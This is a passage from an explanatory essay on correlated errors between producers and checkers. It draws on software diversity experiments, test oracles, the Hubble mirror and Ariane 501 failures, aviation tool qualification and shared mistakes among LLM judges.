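In the parking example, suppose developers using method A have a 50% chance of failing on New Year notices, while developers using method B have a 50% chance of failing on a different 1% of notices, which have a deadline just after 29 February. Each method still fails on 0.5% of notices overall, but a program written with method A and one written with method B never fail together, because no notice is hard for both.

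This is an ideal case. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, where researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

Different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. The average of (*t*_A − *t*_B)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives:

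E[*t*_A *t*_B] ≤ (E[*t*_A²] + E[*t*_B²]) / 2

When one program comes from method A and the other from method B, the chance that both fail is no higher than the average of the chances for two A programs and two B programs. Mixing the methods is therefore sensible if they are about equally good. If B is much worse than A, two A programs may still be better than one of each.

### A producer and a checker

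The same formula applies to a producer and a checker. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the producer gets case *x* wrong, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer to it. The share of all answers that are both wrong and passed is then

E[*p m*] = E[*p*] E[*m*] + Cov(*p*, *m*)

Dividing by E[*p*], the producer's overall error rate, gives the share of the producer's errors that the checker misses:

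miss rate on this producer's errors = E[*m*] + Cov(*p*, *m*) / E[*p*]

Suppose a quarter of the cases are hard, and the producer gets 80% of the hard cases wrong and none of the others. The checker catches 40% of errors in hard cases and 80% in easy ones. If someone tested the checker by planting one error in every case, it would catch 70% of them. But all of this producer's errors are in hard cases, so the checker would catch only 40% of them.

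The Virginia and Irvine programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment show how large this effect can be. The Irvine program could check the Virginia one by rejecting any output that differs from its own. The Virginia program made 2,297 errors, and the Irvine program was also wrong on 325 of those inputs, so it would be certain to expose only the other 1,972 errors, or 86%. If the two programs had failed independently, the Irvine program, which is right on 99.9% of inputs, would have been wrong on only about two of the 2,297.

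The formula assumes that, for any given case, the producer's mistake and the checker's are independent. Two language models might break this assumption by favouring the same wrong answer to a question, and the checker would then miss even more mistakes.

The formula also shows how this view fits with the view that checking is easier than producing. When the checker is given a completed sudoku, *m*(*x*) is close to zero for every puzzle, so the covariance is close to zero too, even though some puzzles are too hard for most people to solve. Shared difficulty becomes a problem when the checker has to do much the same thinking as the producer, such as working out what "five days" means.

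Combining several checkers raises the same issue, since an error gets through only if all of them miss it. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used closely related mathematics to study techniques for finding faults in programs in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They concluded that the value of a combination depends on both how good each technique is and how dependent the techniques are.

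### Repeating a check

The simplest way to add checks is to run the same checker again. A system might ask a model to check an answer five times and return the answer only if it passes every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much the extra checks help.

In Han's model, every wrong answer has its own miss rate, α, which is the probability that a single check passes it. An obvious slip might have an α of 0.05 and a plausible misreading an α of 0.95. A wrong answer survives *k* checks with probability α*ᵏ*. If a share *p*₀ of the answers were right at the start and the checker never rejects a right answer, then

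share of passed answers that are right = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) E[α*ᵏ*])

If every error had the same α, each check would remove the same proportion of the remaining errors. But if α varies, the first check mostly removes the errors that are easy to spot. The second check then faces a harder set, and the third a harder set still. Han measures the variation with the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer:

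ρ = Var(α) / (E[α] (1 − E[α]))

A value of 0 means that all errors are equally easy to miss, and a value of 1 means that the checker either always catches a given error or always misses it.

In Han's main example, half of the answers are right at the start, a single check misses 30% of errors on average, and ρ is 0.3. Han models the variation in α with a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. After *j* checks, the next check misses (0.7 + *j*) / (2.33 + *j*) of the remaining errors. The table tracks 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers.

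| Checks passed | Errors left if checks are independent | Share right | Errors left if ρ = 0.3 | Share right | Errors missed by the latest check if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 1,000 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 76.9% | 300 | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 90 | 91.7% | 153 | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 27 | 97.4% | 95 | 91.3% | 62% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.2% | 66 | 93.8% | 69% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.8% | 49 | 95.3% | 74% |

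The first check works equally well in both cases. After five checks, someone who assumes independence would expect 99.8% of the passed answers to be right, but only 95.3% are, and about 49 errors remain instead of two. The fifth check is the same as the first, but it misses 74% of the errors that reach it because the earlier checks have already removed most of those it could catch. Five more checks would raise the share of right answers only to 98.2%.

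These numbers come from a model that Han has tested only on synthetic data. In one test, Han generated verdicts with a known ρ of 0.3, fitted the model to eight verdicts per error and predicted the result of five checks. The prediction was 95.4%, and the true value was 95.3%. The method can therefore recover the right answer when the data follow the model's assumptions, but the test is not evidence that real checkers have a ρ of 0.3.

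Measuring ρ for a real checker should be fairly easy, because it takes a set of the producer's own errors and at least two verdicts on each.

### Errors that always pass

The outlook is worse if the checker never catches some errors. If a share *b* of the wrong answers always passes, no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above

*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) *b*)

Suppose half of the answers are right at the start and 10% of the errors always pass. The limit is then 90.9%.

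This limit is hard to find by experiment. Han simulated one checker that always passes a certain 10% of errors, and another that passes the same errors 97% of the time. With enough checks, only the second would remove all the errors. The two were almost impossible to tell apart with five verdicts per error, but the difference became clear with 50.

Real checkers also reject some right answers, so extra checks can make the results less accurate. In another of Han's examples, a check passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Few right answers pass almost every time, so a long series of checks eventually removes right answers faster than it removes the most convincing wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

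### Trying again until something passes

Many systems use guess-and-check, asking the producer for new answers until one passes. If the checker rejects a right answer, this only causes a delay, since the producer can supply another.

Having the producer try again until an answer passes does not solve the problem of surviving errors. The user sees only the answer that passed all the checks. In Han's main example, 4.7% of the answers that pass five checks are wrong, even if the producer needed several attempts. Each new attempt comes from the same producer and faces the same checks, so the errors that get through are again the ones the checker tends to miss.

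Retrying can lower the share of passed answers that are right if some tasks are much harder for the producer than others. Suppose the producer always gets 50 of 100 tasks right and always gets the other 50 wrong. The checker passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 50 right answers and 15 wrong ones pass, so 76.9% of the passed answers are right.

Now suppose the system retries after each rejection, and each new wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing. Eventually the checker accepts a wrong answer on each of the 50 hard tasks. The system then returns answers to all 100 tasks, but only half are right. If it had reported the first rejections instead, it would have alerted the user to 35 of the 50 tasks that the producer could not do.

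## The view that a check is only as good as its reference

If the clerk in the parking example types "five working days" into the specification by mistake, every checker that relies on the specification will pass the incorrect program. In the formula for a producer and a checker, *m*(*x*) is 1 for every such checker, so adding more checkers or more varied ones removes none of these errors.

The term *test oracle*, meaning the source of the correct output, comes from a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a 1981 definition, he wrote that testing needs an external mechanism to check whether the output is correct, such as a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of the requirements.

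Often no such mechanism exists. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. The difficulty of checking their output is called the *test oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 694 publications, found that researchers had made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on deciding whether the resulting outputs are right.

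### Where oracles come from

A specified oracle is a formal description of what a program should do. For example, a program might store data in a stack, a pile of items from which it removes the newest first. The specification could include the rule that adding an item and then removing the top one leaves the original stack, unless the stack was already full. A test can run these operations and compare the result with the rule. If they disagree, the fault may be in the program or in the rule. Specifications also leave things out and go out of date as the software changes.

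A derived oracle comes from another product of the development work, such as a second program, the documentation or an earlier version of the same program. Testers who compare a new version with the old one assume that the old one was right, so they preserve any fault it had. A tool called Daikon infers rules from the program's own behaviour by running it on many inputs and keeping the properties that always held. Given the faulty parking program, it could infer that a deadline never falls on a weekend, and later tests would enforce the mistake. People can review the inferred rules, but Barr and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

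Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge that applies to almost any program, for instance that it shouldn't crash or leak memory. They need no specification, but a program that returns the wrong date will pass. Even a crash is sometimes the desired result, as in systems designed to find crashes.

When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output. People know about unwritten expectations, but their accuracy depends on what they are shown. Automatic tools tend to generate nonsensical text as test input, and in one set of case studies people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the text resembled real language.

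*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on training testers, treats oracles as heuristics, which help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to wrong ones.

### Testing without the right answer

A tester who has no oracle for a single output may still know how two outputs should be related. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues give the example of the sine function. Few people know the sine of 12, but sin(*x*) always equals sin(π − *x*), so a program that gives different values for 12 and π − 12 must be wrong about at least one of them.

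Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, turned this idea into a general method. A tester takes an input *x*₁, changes it into a related input *x*₂, and checks that the outputs have the relation they should. In symbols, for a function *f*:

*R*_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

For sine, *R*_in is *x*₂ = π − *x*₁ and *R*_out is *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁).

One of their examples is a faulty program for finding the shortest route between two points in a network where every link works in both directions. The program reports a distance of 34 from *c* to *a*, by way of *d* and *b*. In a large network, nobody could easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But the distance from *a* to *c* should also be 34, and the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* should add up to 34. Either test exposes the fault.

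The method also uses tests that a program has passed. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The program correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester assumes a fault may remain and searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40. The program fails to find either, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list.

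A metamorphic relation is still a reference, and it can be incomplete or wrong. A program that returns twice the sine of every number satisfies the sine relation. In the parking example, a tester who understood the rule might require that a notice arriving one day later has a deadline one day later. The faulty program would fail this check, because it gives the same deadline to notices that arrive on Friday and Saturday. A tester who had also misread the rule might require those two deadlines to be the same, which would pass the faulty program and fail a correct one. According to Barr and colleagues, people usually work out the relations by inspecting the program, which makes it easy to adopt any misreading in the program.

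Metamorphic relations are less reliable for language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 was asked whether one statement followed from another. It answered that the evidence was neutral, then changed its answer to "yes" when the testers paraphrased the input. This inconsistency exposed an error without anyone having to label the right answer.

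Over about 560,000 test runs, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the limits of applying such relations to language. For example, many relations require the answer to stay the same after a small change in wording, but such a change can alter the meaning. The models are old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones, but testing a better model would not fix a flawed relation. The same team wrote in *LLMORPH* (2026) that researchers had still done surprisingly little metamorphic testing of language models.

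### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and discovered within two months that it could not focus properly. The design required 70% of a star's light to fall within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of its image. In orbit, that share of the light spread out to 0.7 arcseconds. An investigating board traced the fault to the 2.4-metre main mirror, which was too flat towards its edge. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990) explains how the error occurred.

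The mirror's curve had to differ slightly from a sphere, which made it hard to test. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, used a *null corrector*, a device that makes a correctly curved mirror look spherical during testing. This one had two small mirrors and a lens. Opticians tested the main mirror with it, polished away whatever didn't match the corrector's optical pattern, and tested again.

The parts of the null corrector had to be positioned to within 10 micrometres. To place the lens, technicians used a metal rod of known length and located the end of the rod by reflecting a beam of light off it. A cap with a small hole kept the beam centred on the rod. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken off beside the hole, and the beam apparently reflected off the cap instead of the rod. The adjustment screws could not move the lens as far as the false measurement required, so someone added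 spacers. The lens ended up 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, 130 times the tolerance. Records of the work were missing, but the board reproduced the mistake in a laboratory and considered it the most likely cause.

Perkin-Elmer then polished the main mirror until it matched the null corrector's pattern to within 0.014 wavelengths of the test light, which was better than the contract required. The real error was about 0.4 wavelengths. The final test of the mirror's shape could not reveal this error because the company used the same null corrector, so the test measured only the difference between the mirror and the pattern.

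Two other instruments did reveal the error. One was an inverse null corrector, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. When technicians placed it under the main null corrector, they should have seen straight lines, but they saw a distortion every time and blamed the inverse corrector. The other was a second null corrector made only of lenses, which Perkin-Elmer used in 1981 to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre. Staff dismissed its result because they considered the instrument less precise.

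Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the main null corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified". Nobody had defined these terms, and the board found no record of a certification. After assembly, no one had measured the lens spacing again. The board found that the lens-only corrector was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse corrector to 0.14. Neither was as precise as Perkin-Elmer wanted for the final test, but both could easily detect an error of 0.4 wavelengths.

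Some of the staff were deeply concerned about the conflicting results, but nobody outside their division heard about it. The project was late and over budget. A full test of the assembled optics would have cost about as much as the optics themselves, but a much cruder test could have caught an error this large. Kodak had also made a backup mirror using different test equipment, but nobody used it as a cross-check.

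The polishing and the final test used the same reference, so more careful polishing only brought the mirror closer to the wrong shape. The same problem can arise when a coding agent revises a program until it passes a test suite and the user then accepts the program because it passed.

Perkin-Elmer had evidence from outside this loop, but its staff overruled it because it came from instruments ranked as less precise. A disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which one is wrong. But this discrepancy was larger than the less precise instruments' own errors could explain, and the staff could have checked that.

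No one had touched the faulty null corrector since the early 1980s, so investigators could measure its error and work out the mirror's true shape. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993, according to NASA.

### Too loose or too strict

A reference that is looser than the authoritative standard causes false acceptances, and one that is stricter causes false rejections.

Barr and colleagues define the two errors by comparing a real oracle, *D*, with an imaginary one, *G*, that always gives the right verdict. For any behaviour *a* of the program:

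- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so everything it accepts is right.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so it accepts everything that is right.

In general, they write, a test oracle cannot be both.

Michael Bolton, who teaches software testing, gives examples of each error in *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (2015), a post on the blog DevelopSense. A test that looked only at the value would be too loose, because it would pass a calculator that works out 2 + 2 but displays the 4 in white on a white background. A test is too strict if it fails a program over the tenth decimal place when the user needs only the first two or three.

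An error in the reference can also make a check accept a wrong answer and reject the right one. For example, a test that expects Wednesday when the right deadline is Monday passes a program that returns Wednesday and fails one that returns Monday. Such errors can reverse the ranking of two models. If an answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, while a model that makes only the key's five mistakes scores 100. A model is most likely to share the key's mistakes if a similar model wrote the key.

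False rejections are easier to discover than false acceptances, because somebody with a correct answer has a reason to complain. A false acceptance looks like success, and people rarely re-examine work that has passed. Adding tests to a loose test suite reduces false acceptances, but each new test may impose a requirement that the user never had. Coding benchmarks and the reference answers that developers give to LLM judges can err in either direction.

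### When people disagree about what is right

This view assumes that there is a standard for the reference to match. Bolton argues that an output is correct only relative to some model, theory or principle. The temperature outdoors, for example, depends on whether the thermometer is in the sun or the shade, and over grass or pavement. Two good thermometers can therefore disagree without either being faulty, whereas the disagreement between Perkin-Elmer's null correctors meant that at least one of them was faulty.

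Many tasks that people give to AI models are more like the thermometers. Readers may disagree about which of two summaries is better, and no higher authority can settle it. If their judgments are the only standard, a supposed false acceptance may be only a difference in taste. Barr and colleagues note that one could treat human oracles as always correct, which would make correctness a subjective assessment.

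One answer is that people can often recognise a wrong output without knowing or agreeing on the right one. A cosine is never greater than 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the input was. Bolton accepts this point, which Weyuker had also made, and defines an oracle as a means of recognising a problem. A reader of Bolton's post, testing software for complex calculations, found two faults while waiting for an expert to supply the expected results. The signs included a value that rose when it should have fallen. Readers who disagree about the style of a summary can still agree that it shouldn't contain a sales figure that the source document contradicts. A checker that misses the figure makes a false acceptance by any of their standards.

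That answer doesn't cover matters of taste, where a developer has to decide whose judgments count and a checker's measured accuracy is how often it agrees with those people. The reference should also record where they disagree. Suppose seven out of ten readers prefer summary A and three prefer summary B. If the answer key lists only A, a checker that passes B is marked wrong, even though three of the ten readers the key is meant to represent would agree with it.

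## The view that independence can be built in, as in safety-critical software

At Perkin-Elmer, doubts about the Hubble mirror never reached anyone outside one division. Engineers of safety-critical software try to prevent this through *independent verification and validation* (IV&V), in which the developers do not control the checkers' work, schedule or funding.

Unlike the statistical independence that Knight and Leveson tested, this kind concerns how organisations arrange their work, so an auditor can confirm it from contracts, budgets and an organisation chart. Those documents don't show whether the people involved make different mistakes.

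### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation from IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Its 2004 edition defined independent verification and validation (IV&V) as work by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers (IEEE, 2005). The current edition is IEEE (2025). The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains what each kind of independence is for. Nancy Leveson, of the Knight and Leveson experiment, chaired the committee that wrote it.

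Technical independence guards against shared misunderstandings. The checkers take no part in the development and work out the problem for themselves. They also need their own tools, because a faulty compiler or simulator could hide the same error from both teams. Where a second tool is impractical, the committee wanted the checkers to test the shared one first.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report to the developers and senior management at the same time. This guards against developers steering the checkers away from weak spots or withholding bad news. Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls the checking budget, so that developers who are running late can't spend it on finishing the product.

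IEEE rates five common arrangements on the three kinds of independence:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
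| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same reviews as the builders | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form of independence where a software failure could kill people or cause a mission to fail. On the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, for example, one Navy laboratory wrote software and a separate one checked it.

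A coding agent that writes and runs its own tests doesn't qualify even as the embedded form in the bottom row, because embedded checkers should not be directly involved in development. A second model that the developer chooses, prompts and pays for is closest to the internal form, even if a different company trained it.

Separation also causes delays. The US Air Force told the committee that the further a checking team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. Outsiders must also first learn a system that an internal team already knows.

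### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A failed seal caused the accident, but the inquiries that followed also looked at how NASA oversaw its software. NASA set up its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme in 1993 and says it resulted directly from recommendations by the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the accident. According to SpaceNews, Congress had provided $12.4 million in 1991, and the programme's building in Fairmont, West Virginia, opened in June 1994.

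The Shuttle software had several layers of checking when Leveson's committee examined it. The companies that wrote the software, such as IBM, had internal checking teams that reported to different managers than the programmers did. Two outside contractors then examined the products again, and one of them, Intermetrics, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. But the outside contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the companies they were checking, so the committee classed their work as modified independent verification and validation (IV&V). The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was separate from the Shuttle programme on the organisation chart, but the programme provided part of its funding.

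According to NASA's software handbook, the agency's independent verification and validation (IV&V) team does its own review of a project's risks and ranks the system's capabilities by priority. The developers therefore don't decide which parts deserve the closest review.

The evidence that independent verification and validation (IV&V) finds more faults is mostly testimony. The Air Force told the committee that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have been missed. NASA's handbook reports that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station surfaced well into operations, despite the work of NASA's best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives reveal new problems. Both organisations run or pay for IV&V, and neither gives figures.

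Counting the faults that independent verification and validation (IV&V) teams find would not show whether their independence helps, because an extra team also adds hours of checking. A fair comparison would give the same number of hours to additional reviewers from the developer's own staff.

The Air Force also believed that developers take more care when they know a capable team will examine their work. If so, counting the faults that the team finds misses some of the benefit of the review. That part of the benefit may not carry over to AI, because there is no reason to expect a language model to work more carefully under review unless it is trained or instructed to.

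### Independence in aviation software

Developers of aircraft software usually follow a document called DO-178C. The European regulator, EASA, accepts it as a way of showing that software meets the rules. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level, which depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft.

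Developers must satisfy some of the objectives "with independence". As Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains, this means that somebody who did not produce an item must verify it. That is a much weaker condition than IEEE's, since a colleague at the next desk would meet it. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, counts the objectives as follows:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
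|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more. So when a failure could destroy the aircraft, the main extra demand is that more of the work is checked by someone who didn't produce it.

A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools. If developers use a tool to meet an objective and nobody verifies its output, they must *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it is fit for that use. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard that DO-178C sets for this: developers must be able to place "at least equivalent" confidence in the tool as in the process it replaces.

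The rules separate tools that could put an error into the software, such as code generators, from tools that could only fail to notice one, such as test programs. In Rapita Systems' table, a tool that writes level A software needs TQL-1, the strictest of five qualification levels, while a checking tool used to justify dropping some other process needs only TQL-4.

Either kind of tool can go without qualification if someone independently verifies its output, according to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an unofficial discussion paper from FAS, a forum on aeronautical software.

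### What the rule would ask of an LLM judge

A model that writes flight software could insert errors, but it needs no qualification if an engineer checks all its output against the requirements. If an LLM judge replaced the engineer, the developers would have to qualify the judge, because it could miss an error and nobody verifies its verdicts. They would also have to qualify the first model unless the judge passed qualification.

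To show "at least equivalent" confidence, the developers would need to know what share of errors the engineer used to catch, and show that the judge catches at least as large a share of the errors this producer makes. Few organisations have measured how much their engineers catch, and the judge's share can change whenever the producer is replaced with a newer model. If the developers also used the judge's approval to justify less testing, the judge would fall under a stricter criterion.

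They could not avoid the work by having a third model check the judge. DO-330 applies the same reasoning to tools used to build or verify other tools. FAS confirms that these tools also need qualification at the four strictest levels, unless somebody verifies their output. The chain of checks therefore has to end with a person or a qualified tool.

Developers commonly train models on an LLM judge's scores, and the judge's mistakes then help to shape the model. The lighter treatment of checking tools is a poor fit for this use because it assumes that a checker cannot put errors into the product. There is a good case for treating such a judge as strictly as a code generator.

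None of this binds AI developers outside aviation. DO-330 is not specific to one industry, but a field that adopts it must define its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification, according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*.

### The beta factor

Industrial safety engineers quantify shared failures. IEC 61508 is a standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. A plant may have two separate channels, either of which can shut it down. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other, for example because both sensors sit in the same flooded cabinet.

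exida, a safety consultancy, gives a simplified formula for two such channels. Let λ be the rate at which a channel develops dangerous faults that nobody notices until the next test, and *T* the time between tests. Then, averaged over time:

chance that the system fails when needed = ((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

The first term covers separate faults in the two channels, and the second covers faults that hit both at once. The second term has the same form as the formula for a single channel, λ*T*/2, because two channels are no better than one against a shared fault. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the full version, which also allows for repair times and faults that the system detects itself.

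Suppose each channel develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and engineers test it every year, so that λ*T* is 0.02.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure when needed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 0.013% | 1 in 7,500 |
| Two channels, β = 1% | 0.023% | 1 in 4,300 |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.11% | 1 in 900 |
| Two channels, β = 100% | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |

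With a β of 10%, the system fails about eight times as often as it would if its channels failed independently, and shared faults cause 90% of the failures. A third channel would not help much, because in the 61508 Association's formulas, a system that needs two working channels out of three has the same term for shared faults as a system with two. β limits the benefit of extra channels just as errors that always pass limit the benefit of extra checks in Han's model.

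Engineers usually have to estimate β before they have any failure data. IEC 61508 provides a method for this, but it deals with hardware. Channels can have far more of their software faults in common. If both channels run the same program, they share every fault in it, and β for software faults is 100%.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two guidance units with identical hardware and software. One supplied measurements to the rocket's computer, and the other stood by as a backup.

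Both units were running a routine that is useful only before lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that staff could quickly restart a countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its developers kept the routine, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit did the same. It sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data and used to steer.

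Shutting down and switching to a backup is sensible when a component breaks at random. Neither unit had broken, but the Board found that the Ariane programme's culture was to address only random failures of that kind.

The developers had considered this type of error. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together, and they also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.

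The tests had the same gap as the specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody fed it the accelerations of an Ariane 5 flight, although this was feasible on the ground and would have exposed the fault. In simulations of complete flights, engineers replaced the real units with software models. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

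Two differently written programs might have survived, but an independent team that checked the unit against its specification would probably have approved it. Reviews at every level of the project involved all the major partners and some outside experts, yet nobody realised that the tests were inadequate. The Board said the review process contributed to the failure. It recommended including trajectory data in the specifications and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of the arguments, rather than confirm that someone had done the checks.

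That last recommendation bears on the main criticism of organisational independence, that people in separate organisations can still think alike. IEEE and the National Research Council recognise part of this problem, but both treat greater separation as the remedy. IEEE warns that an internal team may overlook an error because it shares the assumptions that hid the error from the developers. The Council adds that an embedded team may approve a group's bad decision without realising it. But Ariane's partners were separate organisations, and they had agreed on the assumption that led to the rocket's destruction. Managerial and financial independence can stop a manager from suppressing a finding, but it can't ensure that anyone makes the finding.

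### Safety arguments with two legs

Another approach is to combine different kinds of evidence. In a *two-legged* safety argument, one leg might be a proof that the program meets its specification, and the other a long series of tests. A UK defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested this combination. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence the second leg adds.

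Littlewood and Wright imagined a safety system claimed to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In their example, the verifiers report that the program satisfies its specification, and it passes all 4,602 tests. (In a simpler model with a perfect test oracle, that many successful tests would give 99% confidence in the claim.) They then calculated the remaining doubt, the probability that the claim is false, for experts who start with different beliefs.

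The proof depends on the specification being right, and the tests depend on the oracle being right. In one example, the expert starts out 65% sure of the specification and 50% sure of the oracle. The proof and the tests each leave a doubt of 12% when used alone, and 4.5% when used together. Adding the second removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but simply multiplying 12% by 12% would give only 1.4%.

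The link between the two assumptions can matter far more than this. In another example, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and in the model a program always passes verification against a wrong specification. If the oracle is right in all of those cases, the tests can still expose a bad program, and the doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is wrong in all of them, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high. The visible evidence is the same in both situations, a verified program and 4,602 passed tests. The parking program would be in the second situation if the clerk had typed "working days" and the testers had taken their expected dates from the clerk's text.

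A successful second leg can lower confidence. When the two assumptions are very closely linked, the expert in Littlewood and Wright's model is slightly less confident after a successful proof and successful tests than after successful tests alone. In the model, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification but often fails against a correct one, so a pass is some evidence that the specification is wrong. With one set of their figures, the pass alone raises the probability of a wrong specification from 20% to 33%. This also gives the expert more reason to doubt the oracle, and therefore the test results.

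Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this would happen when real experts judge real systems. They derive all their figures from the beliefs of imaginary experts, so the figures show how a shared assumption can cause harm, but not how often it does.

### Applying the practice to AI

Some recent proposals apply parts of this tradition to AI. Sion and April's rule that a person must approve the required evidence in advance gives the verifier some managerial independence, because the builder can no longer choose what counts as proof. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a new way to calculate confidence in a safety argument, based on how the argument breaks its main claim into smaller ones. A developer could use such a method to argue that an AI system is safe, but would still have to judge whether pieces of evidence share an assumption.

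An outside organisation that evaluates AI models could meet all of IEEE's conditions on management and money. It would choose its own tasks, publish its findings without the developer's approval, and get its budget, including computing costs, from a source other than the developer. Technical independence would be harder, because evaluators often grade answers with an LLM judge, and only a few companies make the strongest models. Under the National Research Council's advice on shared tools, evaluators would test the judge on known errors before relying on it. Without that test, two evaluators with separate staff, managers and budgets could use the same judge and fail on the same case, as Ariane's two guidance units did.

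## Do model checkers accept the mistakes that models like them make?

Two evaluators could avoid relying on the same judge by choosing models from different companies. That helps only if the models make different mistakes, but answers to standard test questions suggest that models from different companies often make the same ones.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose among the three at random. They picked the same one 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with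 ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

If two chatbots give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, someone who trusts them when they agree will miss those errors.

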